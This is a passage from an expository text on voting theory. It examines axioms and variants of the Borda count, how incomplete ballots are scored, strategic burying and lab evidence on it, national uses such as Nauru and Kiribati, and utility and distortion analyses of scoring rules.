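They start by comparing x and y using only the part of each ballot from one to the other. The total for x is the number of voters who prefer x to y, plus the number of candidates each of those voters places between the two. The total for y is calculated the same way. In the five-voter example, A gets 3 + 0 = 3 against B, and B gets 2 + 2 = 4, because C is between B and A on two ballots. The difference between the totals always equals the difference between the two candidates' Borda scores.

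One axiom requires this comparison to decide the order of x and y when only voters on one side place anyone between them. Under another, pairwise compensation, the social order of x and y must stay the same if one voter who prefers x moves x down past a candidate between them and another who prefers y moves x up past a candidate between them. Repeating such changes eventually leaves no one between x and y on any of one side's ballots, and the first axiom then applies. These two axioms alone characterise the Borda count.

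For Black's rule, Barberà and Bossert impose them only when there is no Condorcet winner, and add that a Condorcet winner must come first whenever one exists. To keep the changes from creating a Condorcet winner halfway through the argument, they add a fourth axiom. If new candidates join at the top of every ballot and there is still no Condorcet winner, the order of the old candidates must not change. They can then place a cycle of new candidates, none of whom beats all the others, above the old ones and make the changes below it.

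The theorem makes Black's rule less arbitrary, but I doubt it would persuade a critic of the Borda count, since the comparison axiom assumes that one candidate in between counts for as much as one extra voter. When there is a Condorcet winner, Barberà and Bossert don't specify the order of the other candidates, so an organiser who needs a full ranking could order them by Borda score.

### When more support makes a candidate lose

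Under the Borda count, moving a candidate up on some ballots can never hurt it. This property is called monotonicity, and repeated removal can destroy it. Under Baldwin's rule, eleven voters are enough:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| 4 | B, A, C | B, A, C |

The scores are initially 12 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. B is removed, and A beats C 7 to 4. Then two voters move A from second place to first, which raises A to 14 and lowers C to 9. C is now removed instead of B, and B beats A 6 to 5.

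Under Nanson's rule, ranking the winner higher on a ballot can't make it lose when there are three candidates, but it can when there are four. Suppose nine voters cast 3 DABC, 2 BCAD, 2 CABD, 1 CDAB and 1 BACD ballots. The average score is 13.5, and A has 15 points, B and C have 14 each and D has 11. D is removed, and the recount gives A 10, B 9 and C 8, so A wins. If the BACD voter instead moves A from second to first, B drops to 13 and is removed together with D. C then beats A by 5 to 4. Strict Nanson gives the same two results.

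Black's rule doesn't have this defect. Moving a candidate up can't undo any of its head-to-head wins, lower its Borda score or make a rival the Condorcet winner.

A voter can also hurt their favourite candidate by voting. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, six voters cast two ballots each of ACB, BAC and CBA, and all three candidates tie. If a seventh voter casts the ballot CAB, Baldwin and strict Nanson remove B and elect A, who beats C by 4 to 3, so C loses the share of first place it had without that voter. Nanson's rule also removes A, whose score is exactly average, and elects C. With three candidates, Nanson's rule never gives a voter a reason to abstain in this sense. With four or more, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives a voter such a reason, which Hervé Moulin first proved in 1988 for rules without ties.

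### The record of use

The University of Melbourne used Nanson's rule for its elections until 1983. The rule's best-documented public trial was in Marquette, Michigan, where the city commission adopted it in 1918. According to Gruber (2025), in *Nanson's voting method*, a first choice in Marquette earned one point, a second choice two and a third choice three. Lower totals were therefore better, so officials removed the candidates above the average instead of those below it.

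Only three elections in fifteen years had enough candidates to need the count. In 1920, officials threw out at least 100 ballots because the form confused voters. In 1928, many people suspected two candidates of arranging for their supporters to swap second-place votes to defeat a third, though nobody proved it. After another three-way race in 1932, the winner promised to have the system repealed, and the city returned to plurality voting in February 1933. Residents also complained that the method was hard to understand and expensive to count.

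In all three elections, the winner had the most first choices, so plurality voting would have elected the same people from the same ballots. The elections show that a small city can run the count and that voters may distrust it, but they include no case in which the rule elected a majority's candidate who would otherwise have lost. Computers have since removed most of the expense of counting, but the result is still hard to explain, especially when a candidate with a higher Borda total loses.

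Interest in public use has returned. In 2022 Maskin and the law professor Edward Foley proposed replacing instant-runoff voting in the United States with Total Vote Runoff, a close relative of Baldwin's rule. In *Reform for Realists*, Parsons and Hutchinson (2025) say it is too early for state or federal elections to use rules that elect Condorcet winners. They recommend studying private organisations first and then trying the rules in cities.

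## Handling incomplete and strategic ballots

Everything so far assumes that voters rank all the candidates sincerely. In practice, some voters rank only one or two candidates, and some rank a strong rival to their favourite lower than they really place it. The two problems are connected because the scoring of short ballots affects what a voter can gain by leaving a candidate off.

### Scoring a ballot that stops early

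Suppose there are five candidates and a voter ranks only A and B, in that order. *Zero scoring* gives A and B their usual points and everyone else nothing. *Averaged scoring* shares the unused points, here 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, equally among the unranked candidates. Under the *modified Borda count*, a shorter ballot awards fewer points. If a voter ranks only k candidates, first place is worth k points and the last ranked place is worth 1.

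| Method | A | B | C, D and E, each | Ballot total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Averaged scoring | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Modified Borda count | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Of the three methods, only averaged scoring gives an incomplete ballot the same total as a complete one, which is 10 points for five candidates. It therefore also keeps the average candidate score at n(m−1)/2 for n ballots and m candidates. A ballot that ranks k candidates gives k(2m−k−1)/2 points under zero scoring and k(k+1)/2 under the modified count, so an auditor needs to know how many ballots there are of each length to check the total.

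Averaged scoring gives the same scores as replacing the short ballot with two complete ballots of half weight, (A, B, C, D, E) and (A, B, E, D, C), which list the unranked candidates in opposite orders. The bounds for weighted rankings therefore still hold, although scores can now end in a half. A Condorcet winner still scores above average, and a Condorcet loser below it. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, use a similar doubling of ballots to prove that averaged scoring never elects a Condorcet loser.

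Zero scoring can do so, for example in an election with 17 voters and four candidates. Eight voters rank only A, five rank B > C > D > A, and four rank D > C > B > A.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | 24 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Averaged scoring | 24 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Modified Borda count | 8 | 19 | 18 | 17 |

A loses to every rival by 9 votes to 8, and B beats everyone. Under zero scoring, A wins and B scores below the average of 19.5, so even Nanson's rule would eliminate B, the Condorcet winner, in the first round. A committee that wants to use an elimination rule on incomplete ballots should use averaged scoring.

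Zero scoring also makes the choice of scale matter. If last place is worth 1 point instead of 0, a ballot ranking only A and B gives the five candidates 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 instead of 4, 3, 0, 0, 0. The ranked candidates' lead over the others grows by a point, so subtracting n from every score no longer converts one tally into the other.

Incomplete ballots can change who wins a Borda count, even with only two candidates. In a 2018 race in San Leandro, California, voters preferred Aguilar to Thomas by 11,902 to 11,358, but more of Thomas's supporters left the other candidate off their ballots. Fox and Bruyns score the ballots with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for an unranked candidate, and Thomas wins by 30,286 to 30,226. With 1 point for first place and 0 for second, leaving the rival off makes no difference, and Aguilar wins.

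### What tells the methods apart

In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss look for the axioms behind each method. They first characterise a class of rules in which ranked candidates get their usual points and a ballot's unranked candidates all share some lower score. The modified count uses smaller numbers but still belongs to this class, because adding the same number of points to every candidate doesn't change their order. Adding 2 points per candidate to the ballot in the first example turns 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 3, 2, 2, 2.

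Most of the axioms for the class, including consistency and continuity, are familiar from Young's and Smith's theorems. One is a weaker form of cancellation, which requires that if every voter ranks the same group of candidates above all others and each pair within the group is tied, either the whole group wins or none of it does. This axiom makes the steps between ranked places equal but does not determine the score for unranked candidates.

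Of these three ways to score incomplete ballots, only averaging satisfies Young's original cancellation axiom. For example, suppose two voters rank only A, one ranks B, C, A, and one ranks C, B, A. Every pair of candidates is tied head-to-head, so the axiom requires a three-way tie. Averaged scoring gives each candidate 4 points. Zero scoring gives A 4 points and the others 3 each, while the modified count gives A 2 points and the others 3 each.

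The axiom that distinguishes zero scoring concerns candidates tied at the bottom of a ballot. If a voter who left out C, D and E now adds C in third place, the axiom requires that this not affect whether D or E wins, unless C becomes a winner. Zero scoring satisfies this because D and E get zero points from the ballot either way. Under averaged scoring, each would drop from 1 point to half a point.

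The modified count is the only rule in the class under which adding C in third place doesn't help C against A and B. C was one place behind B when unranked and still is. Terzopoulou and Endriss build their third axiom on this idea.

Anyone persuaded by Young's theorem therefore has a good reason to average. The other two axioms are harder to defend as principles of fairness, and people usually argue for those methods by pointing to how voters will respond to them.

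### Does a short ballot help the voter's favourite?

With five candidates, a ballot that names only A puts A 4 points ahead of each rival under zero scoring, 2.5 ahead under averaged scoring and 1 ahead under the modified count. A complete ballot with A first puts A 1, 2, 3 and 4 points ahead of the other four candidates. Under zero scoring, a voter who cares only about electing A therefore does best to name nobody else. If every voter names only their favorite, the election becomes a plurality vote. Under averaged scoring, leaving off B lowers B's score but raises the scores of the candidates the voter would have ranked at the bottom.

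The modified count instead rewards voters for ranking more candidates, sometimes excessively. A mayoral election in Easthampton, Massachusetts, had as many as 66 candidates. A voter who ranked three of them would give their favourite 3 points, while one who ranked all 66 would give theirs 65. The second voter may just have been more willing to rank unfamiliar candidates arbitrarily.

Fox and Bruyns recounted the ballots from 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. They asked how often a losing candidate could have won if some voters had changed their ballots in a particular way:

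| Outcome | Zero | Averaged | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loser could win if supporters ranked fewer candidates | 46.6% | 22.3% | Never |
| A loser could win if voters moved it above their favourite | 10.0% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| The Condorcet winner lost | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% |

These figures measure opportunities and don't predict what voters would do. Some of the opportunities would require thousands of people to coordinate. The voters filled in their ballots for instant-runoff counts, and might have ranked more or fewer names under a points system. The zero-scoring figures use the scale on which last place is worth 1, so the 46.6 percent figure probably overstates the problem on a scale that ends at 0.

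The methods usually elect the same candidate, but not always. In a 2022 race for Alaska's House of Representatives, Vance had 52 percent of the first places, and most of her supporters ranked nobody else. On the scale from 2 to 0, the ballots give these totals:

| Method | Vance | Flora | Bryant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | 10,343 | 9,336 | 3,138 |
| Averaged scoring | 11,259.5 | 11,352 | 5,945.5 |
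| Modified Borda count | 6,436 | 7,628 | 3,013 |

Averaged scoring gives Flora half a point from each of the 3,907 voters who named only Vance. This election was the only one of the 228 with a majority winner in which averaged scoring elected a different candidate. The organiser has to choose the scoring method before the vote, because choosing it afterwards would amount to choosing the winner.

### Burying a rival

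Under any of these methods, voters can also submit a complete but insincere ballot. In the five-voter example, suppose the two B supporters truly rank the candidates B, A, C. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 8 points, B has 7 and C has 0. But if these two voters put C above A, B wins with 7 points, while A has 6 and C has 2. This tactic, called burying, involves ranking a strong rival below candidates the voter likes less, because the rival loses a point for each place it drops.

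Both voters have to take part, since one alone could only produce a tie. If the organiser accepts short ballots, the two voters can instead list only B. Under zero scoring, B again wins by 7 to 6, without the two voters having to give C any points. Averaged scoring produces a 7–7 tie. Under the modified count, A wins by 6 to 5.

Burying also weakens Maskin's argument that a candidate ranked between two others is evidence of a strong preference between those two. The insincere ballot B, C, A looks the same as a sincere one, but these voters put C in the middle only because they want A to lose.

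When both sides bury, a candidate that almost nobody wants can win. Suppose ten voters truly rank A, B, C, ten rank B, A, C and one ranks C, A, B. Sincere ballots give A 31 points, B 30 and C 2. If the first two groups each bury the other's favourite by ranking it last, A scores 21, B 20 and C 22. C wins although 20 of the 21 voters think it is the worst candidate. Switching to Black's rule or an elimination rule wouldn't help, because C is also the Condorcet winner on these ballots.

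Borda reportedly answered critics by saying that his method was meant only for honest men, but every reasonable rule sometimes gives voters a reason to vote insincerely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three candidates can win, only a dictatorship never gives voters a reason to misreport their rankings. So it is more useful to ask how often voters exploit a given rule than whether they can.

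### What voters did in the laboratory

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested this with 144 subjects at the University of Bonn. Committees of three voted on four options by Borda count, and payments gave each member a reason to prefer some options to others:

| Member | Preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Informed member | W, X, Y, Z |
| Second member | X, W, Y, Z |
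| Third member | Y, X, W, Z |

On the scale from 3 to 0, sincere ballots give X 7 points, W 6, Y 5 and Z 0. The informed member knew everyone's preferences, while the other two members knew only their own. The informed member could bury X by voting W, Z, Y, X, and W would then win with 6 points to 5 each for X and Y. This was worth 5 units of the experimental currency, or €1.50.

When all three voted at the same time, informed members tried to change the winner in this way in only 11 percent of cases in one version of the experiment and 17 percent in another. When they could also see the other ballots before voting, they did so in 50 and 52 percent of the cases where it was possible. The two versions differed in which option paid everyone equally, and this had no significant effect.

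Informed members who couldn't see the ballots ranked X, their second choice, first in 47 percent of cases. This gave up a win for W, their first choice, but protected them against a win for Y, which paid them 3 units instead of the 9 they would get from X. If the others voted sincerely, X would win by 8 points to 5. Burying X would leave W only one point ahead of both X and Y, so one unexpected ballot could elect Y.

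Kube and Puppe take the 50 percent rate as an upper limit for real elections because those are more complicated and have less experienced voters. This seems too optimistic, since their subjects were strangers who couldn't make agreements, while parties in real elections can tell thousands of supporters how to rank a rival. Their finding that information matters is more reliable, so an organiser should collect ballots secretly and never publish running totals during voting.

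In another experiment, reported in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, Bassi (2015) had subjects vote under plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Subjects voted sincerely most often under plurality, where they also most often chose a best response, meaning a vote that served their interests as well as possible given how the others voted. They did both least often under the Borda count. Its complexity evidently didn't stop people from voting strategically, though it did make their strategies less effective.

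### Discarding extreme scores

One possible defence is to give less weight to a candidate's best and worst places, as judges do in some Olympic sports. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, in *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules*, study such rules. In one of their examples, four travellers rank six restaurants, and the three leading restaurants receive these points:

| Restaurant | Points from the four ballots | Borda score | Without highest and lowest |
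|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 3, 3 | 14 | 6 |
| B | 3, 5, 1, 4 | 13 | 7 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | 8 |

C wins once the extreme scores are removed, so if the traveller who ranked C last did so to bury it, the tactic fails. In simulations with several models of how voters form their rankings, Goldsmith and colleagues found that a single voter could manipulate some of these rules less often than the Borda count.

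The protection is limited, because a group of buriers can easily outnumber the scores that the rule discards. The rule also violates consistency, the property on which Young built his case. With the three ballots ABCDE, BCADE and DEACB, B wins after the rule drops each candidate's highest and lowest scores. If three identical voters replace each of these voters, A wins, because the rule now discards a smaller share of the scores. Consistency would require B to win again.

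### Why computational difficulty is little protection

A single voter who knows the candidates' scores from the other ballots can easily work out the best insincere ballot. The voter puts the favourite first and then lists the rivals from lowest score to highest, so that the strongest rival gets 0 points. If this ballot doesn't make the favourite win, no other ballot will.

Two voters face a harder problem, because they have to divide the low places between them so that no rival gets too many points in total. This resembles dealing the cards in the exact test of a tally, and Davies and colleagues proved that it can be just as hard (see the section on tallies).

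But such a proof covers the worst case, and a particular election may be easy to manipulate. The two B supporters in the five-voter example only have to decide whether neither, one or both of them will bury A. Even with five candidates, each voter has only 24 possible ballots that rank their favourite first. A coalition with a few more members than it needs can also succeed without the best possible plan.

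The hard problem also assumes that the coalition knows everyone else's ballots. Kube and Puppe's results suggest that voters usually lack this knowledge. Parties with good polling have some of it, and they also have computers to help work out a strategy.

### When sincere voting is safe

Burying is impossible if the only rankings that voters can hold or submit are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the equivalent cycle for more candidates. Such preferences could arise if a town wants to put a clinic at one of the stops on a one-way circular bus route, and residents care only about the length of the outward journey. People at stop A would then rank the stops A, B, C, D, and people at stop B would rank them B, C, D, A.

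When all ballots come from such a cycle, as in Maskin's proof, the order of two candidates on a ballot also determines the gap between them. So a resident who prefers one stop to another gives it the largest possible lead by voting sincerely. If a fixed order breaks ties, no resident or group can gain by lying.

Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi prove in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* that, under a mild condition on the variety of preferences, these cycles are also the only sets of rankings on which the Borda count satisfies Arrow's independence condition. Few real decisions have this structure. In the five-voter example, the voters whose true ranking is B, A, C can gain by submitting B, C, A because their true ranking is outside the cycle.

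### National elections

Since 1971, Nauru has elected its parliament with a variant of the Borda count that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly 2002) credits it to the country's Secretary for Justice, Desmond Dowdall, who wanted something simpler than the vote transfers used until then. Districts elect two or four members each, and the candidates with the most points win the seats. Voters must rank every candidate, so the system doesn't need a rule for scoring short ballots.

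Nauru's points make burying less effective near the bottom of the ballot. In the five-voter example, sincere voting gives A 4 points and B 3.5. If the two B supporters bury A, they take only 1/6 of a point from A on each of their ballots, and A still wins with about 3.67.

The large gap between first and second place creates a different temptation, to rank an acceptable candidate with a good chance of winning above one's favourite. Fox and Bruyns tested a scale similar to Nauru's, though not Nauru's own, in which each place earns twice as many points as the place below. Under this scale, shorter ballots could change the winner in 12.1 percent of elections, compared with 22.3 percent under averaged Borda scoring, but moving a compromise candidate to first place could do so in 17.6 percent, compared with 13.8 percent.

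Slovenia's elections for its Italian and Hungarian minority seats use equal point steps between ranks and let voters rank only some of the candidates. Only about 42 percent of voters give a second preference, so the count is often close to a plurality vote. Short ballots may be tactical, but many voters may have no second choice.

The clearest case of organised burying comes from Kiribati, where members of parliament used a Borda count until 2002 to nominate candidates for president. Each member ranked four people, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the highest totals went on to a national plurality election. In 1991 there were eight contenders. According to Reilly, who draws on a study by Howard Van Trease, the governing group and a group of independents agreed to exchange preferences and gave their lower places to weak candidates instead of their strongest opponents. Teburoro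 Tito, the popular leader of the opposition, and Tewareka Tentoa, who led another group, received many first-place points from their own supporters but few from anyone else, and neither reached the national ballot.

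## Reading the scores as estimates of utility

If voters are sincere, one natural aim is to elect the candidate who would do them the most good in total. The good a candidate would do a voter is called the candidate's utility to that voter. An organiser who knew all the utilities could add them up, but a ballot gives only their order. Maskin's argument about candidates in between suggests that a wider gap on a ballot reflects a stronger preference, but not how much stronger. With some assumptions about how utilities vary, we can calculate the best number of points for each place.

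Adding up utilities only makes sense if we can compare one person's utility with another's and the total is what matters. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues accept in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that this doesn't suit every election. They have in mind cases like recommending something to a group of consumers.

### The best points for each place

An organiser can't know how much a particular voter likes their second choice, but may know how much voters like their second choices on average. If a candidate's score on each ballot is the average utility for its place there, the sum of those scores is the candidate's expected total utility. The rule that maximises expected total utility is therefore a scoring rule. Boutilier and colleagues prove this assuming that each voter's utilities are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and that the distribution is symmetric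 across candidates (Maskin's exchangeability).

If a voter's utilities for the m candidates are also independent of each other, the best points are the average sizes of the largest of m random draws, the second largest, and so on. Statisticians call these expected order statistics. When each utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the kth largest is on average

(m+1−k)/(m+1).

With three candidates, this gives 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. We can see why by placing m+1 random points on a circle of circumference 1. The gaps between neighbouring points all have the same average length, 1/(m+1), because nothing distinguishes one gap from another. If we cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it, the other m points are random draws between 0 and 1, and the same gaps separate them from each other and from the ends.

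The steps between places are equal, so the best rule is the Borda count. A candidate with p points on a ballot has an expected utility of (p+1)/(m+1) for that voter, and over n ballots

expected total utility = (Borda score + n)/(m+1).

In the five-voter example, where three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA, the estimates are 3 for B, 2.75 for A and 1.75 for C.

Other distributions can give the same or nearly the same result. With three candidates, any distribution that is symmetric about its average produces equal steps, because the middle draw is on average at the centre. With four candidates and a normal distribution, the best points are about 3, 1.93, 1.07 and 0, so the winner will rarely differ from the Borda winner.

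### When most candidates are mediocre

Equal steps are a poor choice if utilities are skewed. Suppose voters find most candidates mediocre and an occasional one excellent, so that utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The same distribution describes the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random without ageing. If three such bulbs each last a year on average, the first failure comes after an average of 1/3 of a year, because any of the three can fail. The second comes 1/2 a year later and the third a full year after that. The average lifetimes, from shortest to longest, are therefore 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Subtracting 1/3 from each and dividing by 3/2 gives the best points for three candidates, which are 1, 1/3 and 0 from first place to last. On the same scale, Borda's points are 1, 1/2 and 0.

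The difference can change the winner. Suppose 62 percent of voters rank the candidates y, x, z and 38 percent rank them x, z, y. Per hundred voters, the scores are:

| Points for each place | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 138 | 124 | 38 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 (exponential) | 58.7 | 62 | 12.7 |

The Borda count elects x, although y has the higher expected total utility if utilities are exponential. More generally, let p be the share of voters who rank the candidates y, x, z, and let second place be worth s when first place is worth 1. Then x wins if ps + (1−p) > p, or

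s > (2p−1)/p.

The Borda count elects x whenever p is below 2/3, while the exponential points elect x only when p is below 3/5. The five-voter example has this structure with p = 3/5, so A and B tie under the exponential points. If utilities are skewed the other way, with most candidates acceptable and an occasional one dreadful, second place should be worth 2/3, and x wins more often.

An organiser can't tell from the ballots alone which distribution is right, because every ranking is equally likely under all of these assumptions. The assumptions are also unrealistic, since a hundred such voters would almost never use only two of the six possible rankings. Boutilier and colleagues themselves call the model unrealistic. However, the calculation still works if voters resemble each other, as long as a candidate's expected utility to a voter depends only on its place on that voter's ballot.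 A candidate whose supporters are unusually passionate would violate even this weaker condition.

Another result allows some candidates to be better than others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, a paper about training language models, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) suppose that a candidate's utility to a voter is a value common to all voters plus random noise. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every candidate, then under a mild condition the Borda scores of a large enough electorate rank the candidates by average utility. But in such an electorate the better of any two candidates also wins their head-to-head contest. Any rule that elects Condorcet winners would therefore choose the same candidate, so the result is no reason to prefer the Borda count to those rules.

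### Arguing from ignorance again

Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Wei, in *Ranking-Based Voting Revisited*, derive the Borda count without claiming to know how utilities vary. They define utility through a gamble between something very good and something very bad. A candidate's utility is the chance of the good outcome at which the voter would be equally happy with the gamble or the candidate. Utilities then lie between 0 and 1, and a ballot shows only their order. Kosheleva and colleagues choose the probability distribution that fits the ballot and has the most entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to avoid adding information that the ballot doesn't contain. This distribution makes every set of utilities in the right order equally likely. The average utilities are the same as for uniform draws, so the best rule is again the Borda count.

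This argument is a more exact version of Borda's own case for equal steps, and it depends just as heavily on what we claim not to know. If utilities have no upper limit and we know only their average, the maximum-entropy distribution is exponential, which gives three candidates scores of 1, 1/3 and 0 instead of equal steps.

Kosheleva and colleagues add utilities only when those who gain from a decision can compensate those who lose. Otherwise they multiply the utilities, which amounts to adding 1 to a candidate's Borda points on each ballot and multiplying the results. With three ABC ballots and two CBA ballots, A wins the Borda count with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. Under multiplication, B wins with 32 to A's 27 and C's 9. A loses because two voters rank it last, and low places reduce a product more than a sum.

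### Learning the points from ratings

If people have rated similar options before, an organiser can look for the points that would have worked best. Boutilier and colleagues tried this with Jester, a collection of jokes that users had rated from −10 to 10. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 users who had rated all eight, and divided these users into groups of 100. The ratings served as utilities and their order as ballots. For 100 of the groups, a computer spent almost 24 hours searching for the points that would elect the jokes with the highest ratings. It found

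0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.

The steps in the middle are equal, but first place is worth much more than second, and last place much less than seventh.

Boutilier and colleagues then compared rules on the other 406 groups by dividing the total rating of the best joke by that of the winner. The ratio averaged 1.0061 for the Borda count and 1.0086 for the learned points, which had partly fitted noise in the first 100 groups. A rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top three jokes averaged 1.0113. All these losses are tiny, partly because they had shifted the ratings to run from 0 to 20, and adding the same amount to every rating brings such ratios closer to 1. The experiment therefore gives little reason to replace Borda's points with learned ones, but it is weak evidence about elections with higher stakes.

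The Borda count doesn't always elect the best candidate, even when it is the best rule on average. In simulations with 100 voters and uniform utilities, the ratio averaged 1.0069 with three candidates and 1.0027 with twenty.

### Asking voters for their utilities

An organiser could ask voters for their utilities instead of guessing them from rankings. Voters may use different scales, so the organiser needs to adjust the numbers before adding them. Relative utilitarianism, which Mori studies alongside the Borda count, rescales each voter's numbers so that their worst candidate gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds them. The Borda count also gives every voter the same difference between the top and bottom scores, but it spaces the scores in between evenly.

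In the five-voter example, suppose A's three supporters give B an average of t after rescaling. A's total is 3 and B's is 3t + 2, so B wins if t is above 1/3. The Borda count sets t at 1/2, while under relative utilitarianism these three voters determine t.

Such ratings are hard for voters to give. For B's rating of 0.7 to mean what the theory requires, the voter must be equally happy with getting B for certain and with a gamble that gives a 70 percent chance of their favourite and a 30 percent chance of their worst candidate. Few people could answer such questions reliably for ten candidates, and Boutilier and colleagues prefer rankings because most people find them much easier.

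Voters can also gain by exaggerating. If A's supporters report their true score of 0.5 for B, B wins 3.5 to 3, but if they report 0 instead, A wins 3 to 2. If every voter changes their middle scores to 0 or 1, the count becomes approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like.

Even when everyone votes honestly, rescaling gives a voter who barely cares about the result as much influence as one whose livelihood depends on it. Adding a candidate whom some voters detest also shrinks the differences between the other candidates on those voters' ballots, which can change the winner.

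Mori shows that relative utilitarianism is also vulnerable to gerrymandering. Suppose one voter likes x best and y least, another has the opposite preferences, and a third is indifferent. The three votes together produce a tie. If the first and third voters form a district, the district favours x. Rescaling raises this preference to full strength, and it counts twice, so x wins.

Rescaling can also change the best points for rankings. With uniform utilities the steps stay equal, but with exponential utilities and three candidates, the average rescaled value of a second choice is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386, instead of 1/3. In the election with the 62–38 split, y still wins on expected rescaled utility, but only by 62 to 61.95.

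### The worst case

An organiser who doesn't trust any assumption about averages can ask how badly a rule might do. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

(total utility of the best candidate) / (total utility of the winner),

over all ballots and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always elects the best candidate. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey the research, which began with a 2006 paper by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein. Most of it requires each voter's utilities to add up to 1, so that no voter can outweigh the rest by having enormous utilities.

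Even then, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. Four candidates and three equal blocs of voters are enough to prove it:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | a, b, c, d | 1 for a, 0 for the others |
| 1/3 | c, b, d, a | 1 for c, 0 for the others |
| 1/3 | d, b, a, c | 1 for d, 0 for the others |

For every three voters, b gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points and each of the others gets 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. So b wins, although no voter gets any utility from it and any other candidate would fully satisfy a third of the voters. b would win however voters ordered their bottom two, because a favourite can get at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points. To avoid dividing by zero, let each voter give b a small utility e and their favourite 1−e. The ratio of a favourite's total utility to b's is then (1−e)/(3e), which is 33 when e is 0.01 and grows without limit as e shrinks.

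With three candidates, the ratio can grow with the number of voters instead. Suppose 250 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, another 250 rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them b, a, c. Then b wins with 502 points, while a gets 501 and c gets 500. If the last voter values all three equally and the others care only about their favourites, a has about 751 times b's total utility.

The average case leads to the opposite conclusion about the four-candidate election. If utilities are uniformly distributed, b has an expected total of 1.8 for every three voters and each rival has 1.4, so b is the right choice.

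Plurality does better by this measure. At least n/m voters rank its winner first, and each gives their favourite a utility of at least 1/m, so the winner's total utility is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule without randomness can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Boutilier and colleagues get much better guarantees by electing candidates at random. One of their rules tosses a coin to choose between two lotteries. The first gives every candidate the same chance, and the second gives each candidate a chance proportional to their score under the points Nauru uses (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). When the winner's total utility is averaged over the random outcomes, the distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). For ten candidates, this is about 11.5, compared with plurality's guarantee of 100. No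 lottery can make the worst-case distortion grow more slowly than in proportion to √m.

Few people who study voting would choose plurality over the Borda count because of these results. The four-candidate example requires every voter to be almost indifferent between all candidates except one, and still to agree on who comes second. Although elections aren't usually like this, the example is a good reason to be careful when a candidate wins mostly on second places.

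### When utility depends on distance

A less extreme approach places voters and candidates in a space with one or more dimensions, such as a political spectrum. The distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad that candidate is for the voter, so voters rank the nearest candidate first. Distortion is now the winner's total distance from all voters divided by the lowest total distance of any candidate. The three blocs can no longer have arbitrary utilities, because distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct path between two points is never longer than a path through a third.

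The Borda count's distortion in this model is 2m−1, or 5 with three candidates and 19 with ten. To prove the upper limit, let w be the Borda winner, o the candidate with the lowest cost, and D the distance between them. Suppose a share q of the voters prefer w to o. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from o, so the average cost of o is at least qD/2. For each of the other voters, w costs at most D more than o does. Therefore

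cost of w / cost of o ≤ 1 + (1−q)D/(qD/2) = 2/q − 1.

Each voter who prefers w to o gives w a lead of at most m−1 points, while every other voter gives o a lead of at least 1 point. If q is the share of voters who prefer w, then w can win only if q(m−1) is at least 1−q. This means that q is at least 1/m, so the ratio is at most 2m−1.

Clones show that the ratio can get this high. In the five-voter example, suppose A's three supporters are at the same point as A, B's two supporters are halfway between A and B, and C is at the same point as B. If A and B are 1 apart, the voters' total distance is 1 from A and 3 + 1 = 4 from B, the Borda winner, so the ratio is 4. As the share of voters who rank A first approaches 2/3, the ratio approaches 5, and more copies of B raise it further. If we elect A instead, the formula with q = 3/5 gives a worst-case ratio of 7/3.

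Other rules have much better guarantees. Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests, has a distortion of 5 for any number of candidates. No rule without randomness can get below 3, because when voters are evenly split between two candidates, the winner's supporters may be halfway between the two while the loser's supporters are right beside the loser. In *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020), Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah present a rule with a distortion of 3. Changing Borda's points isn't enough to match these rules, since Anshelevich and colleagues report that the distortion of every scoring rule grows with the number of candidates m, at least in proportion to √(log m).

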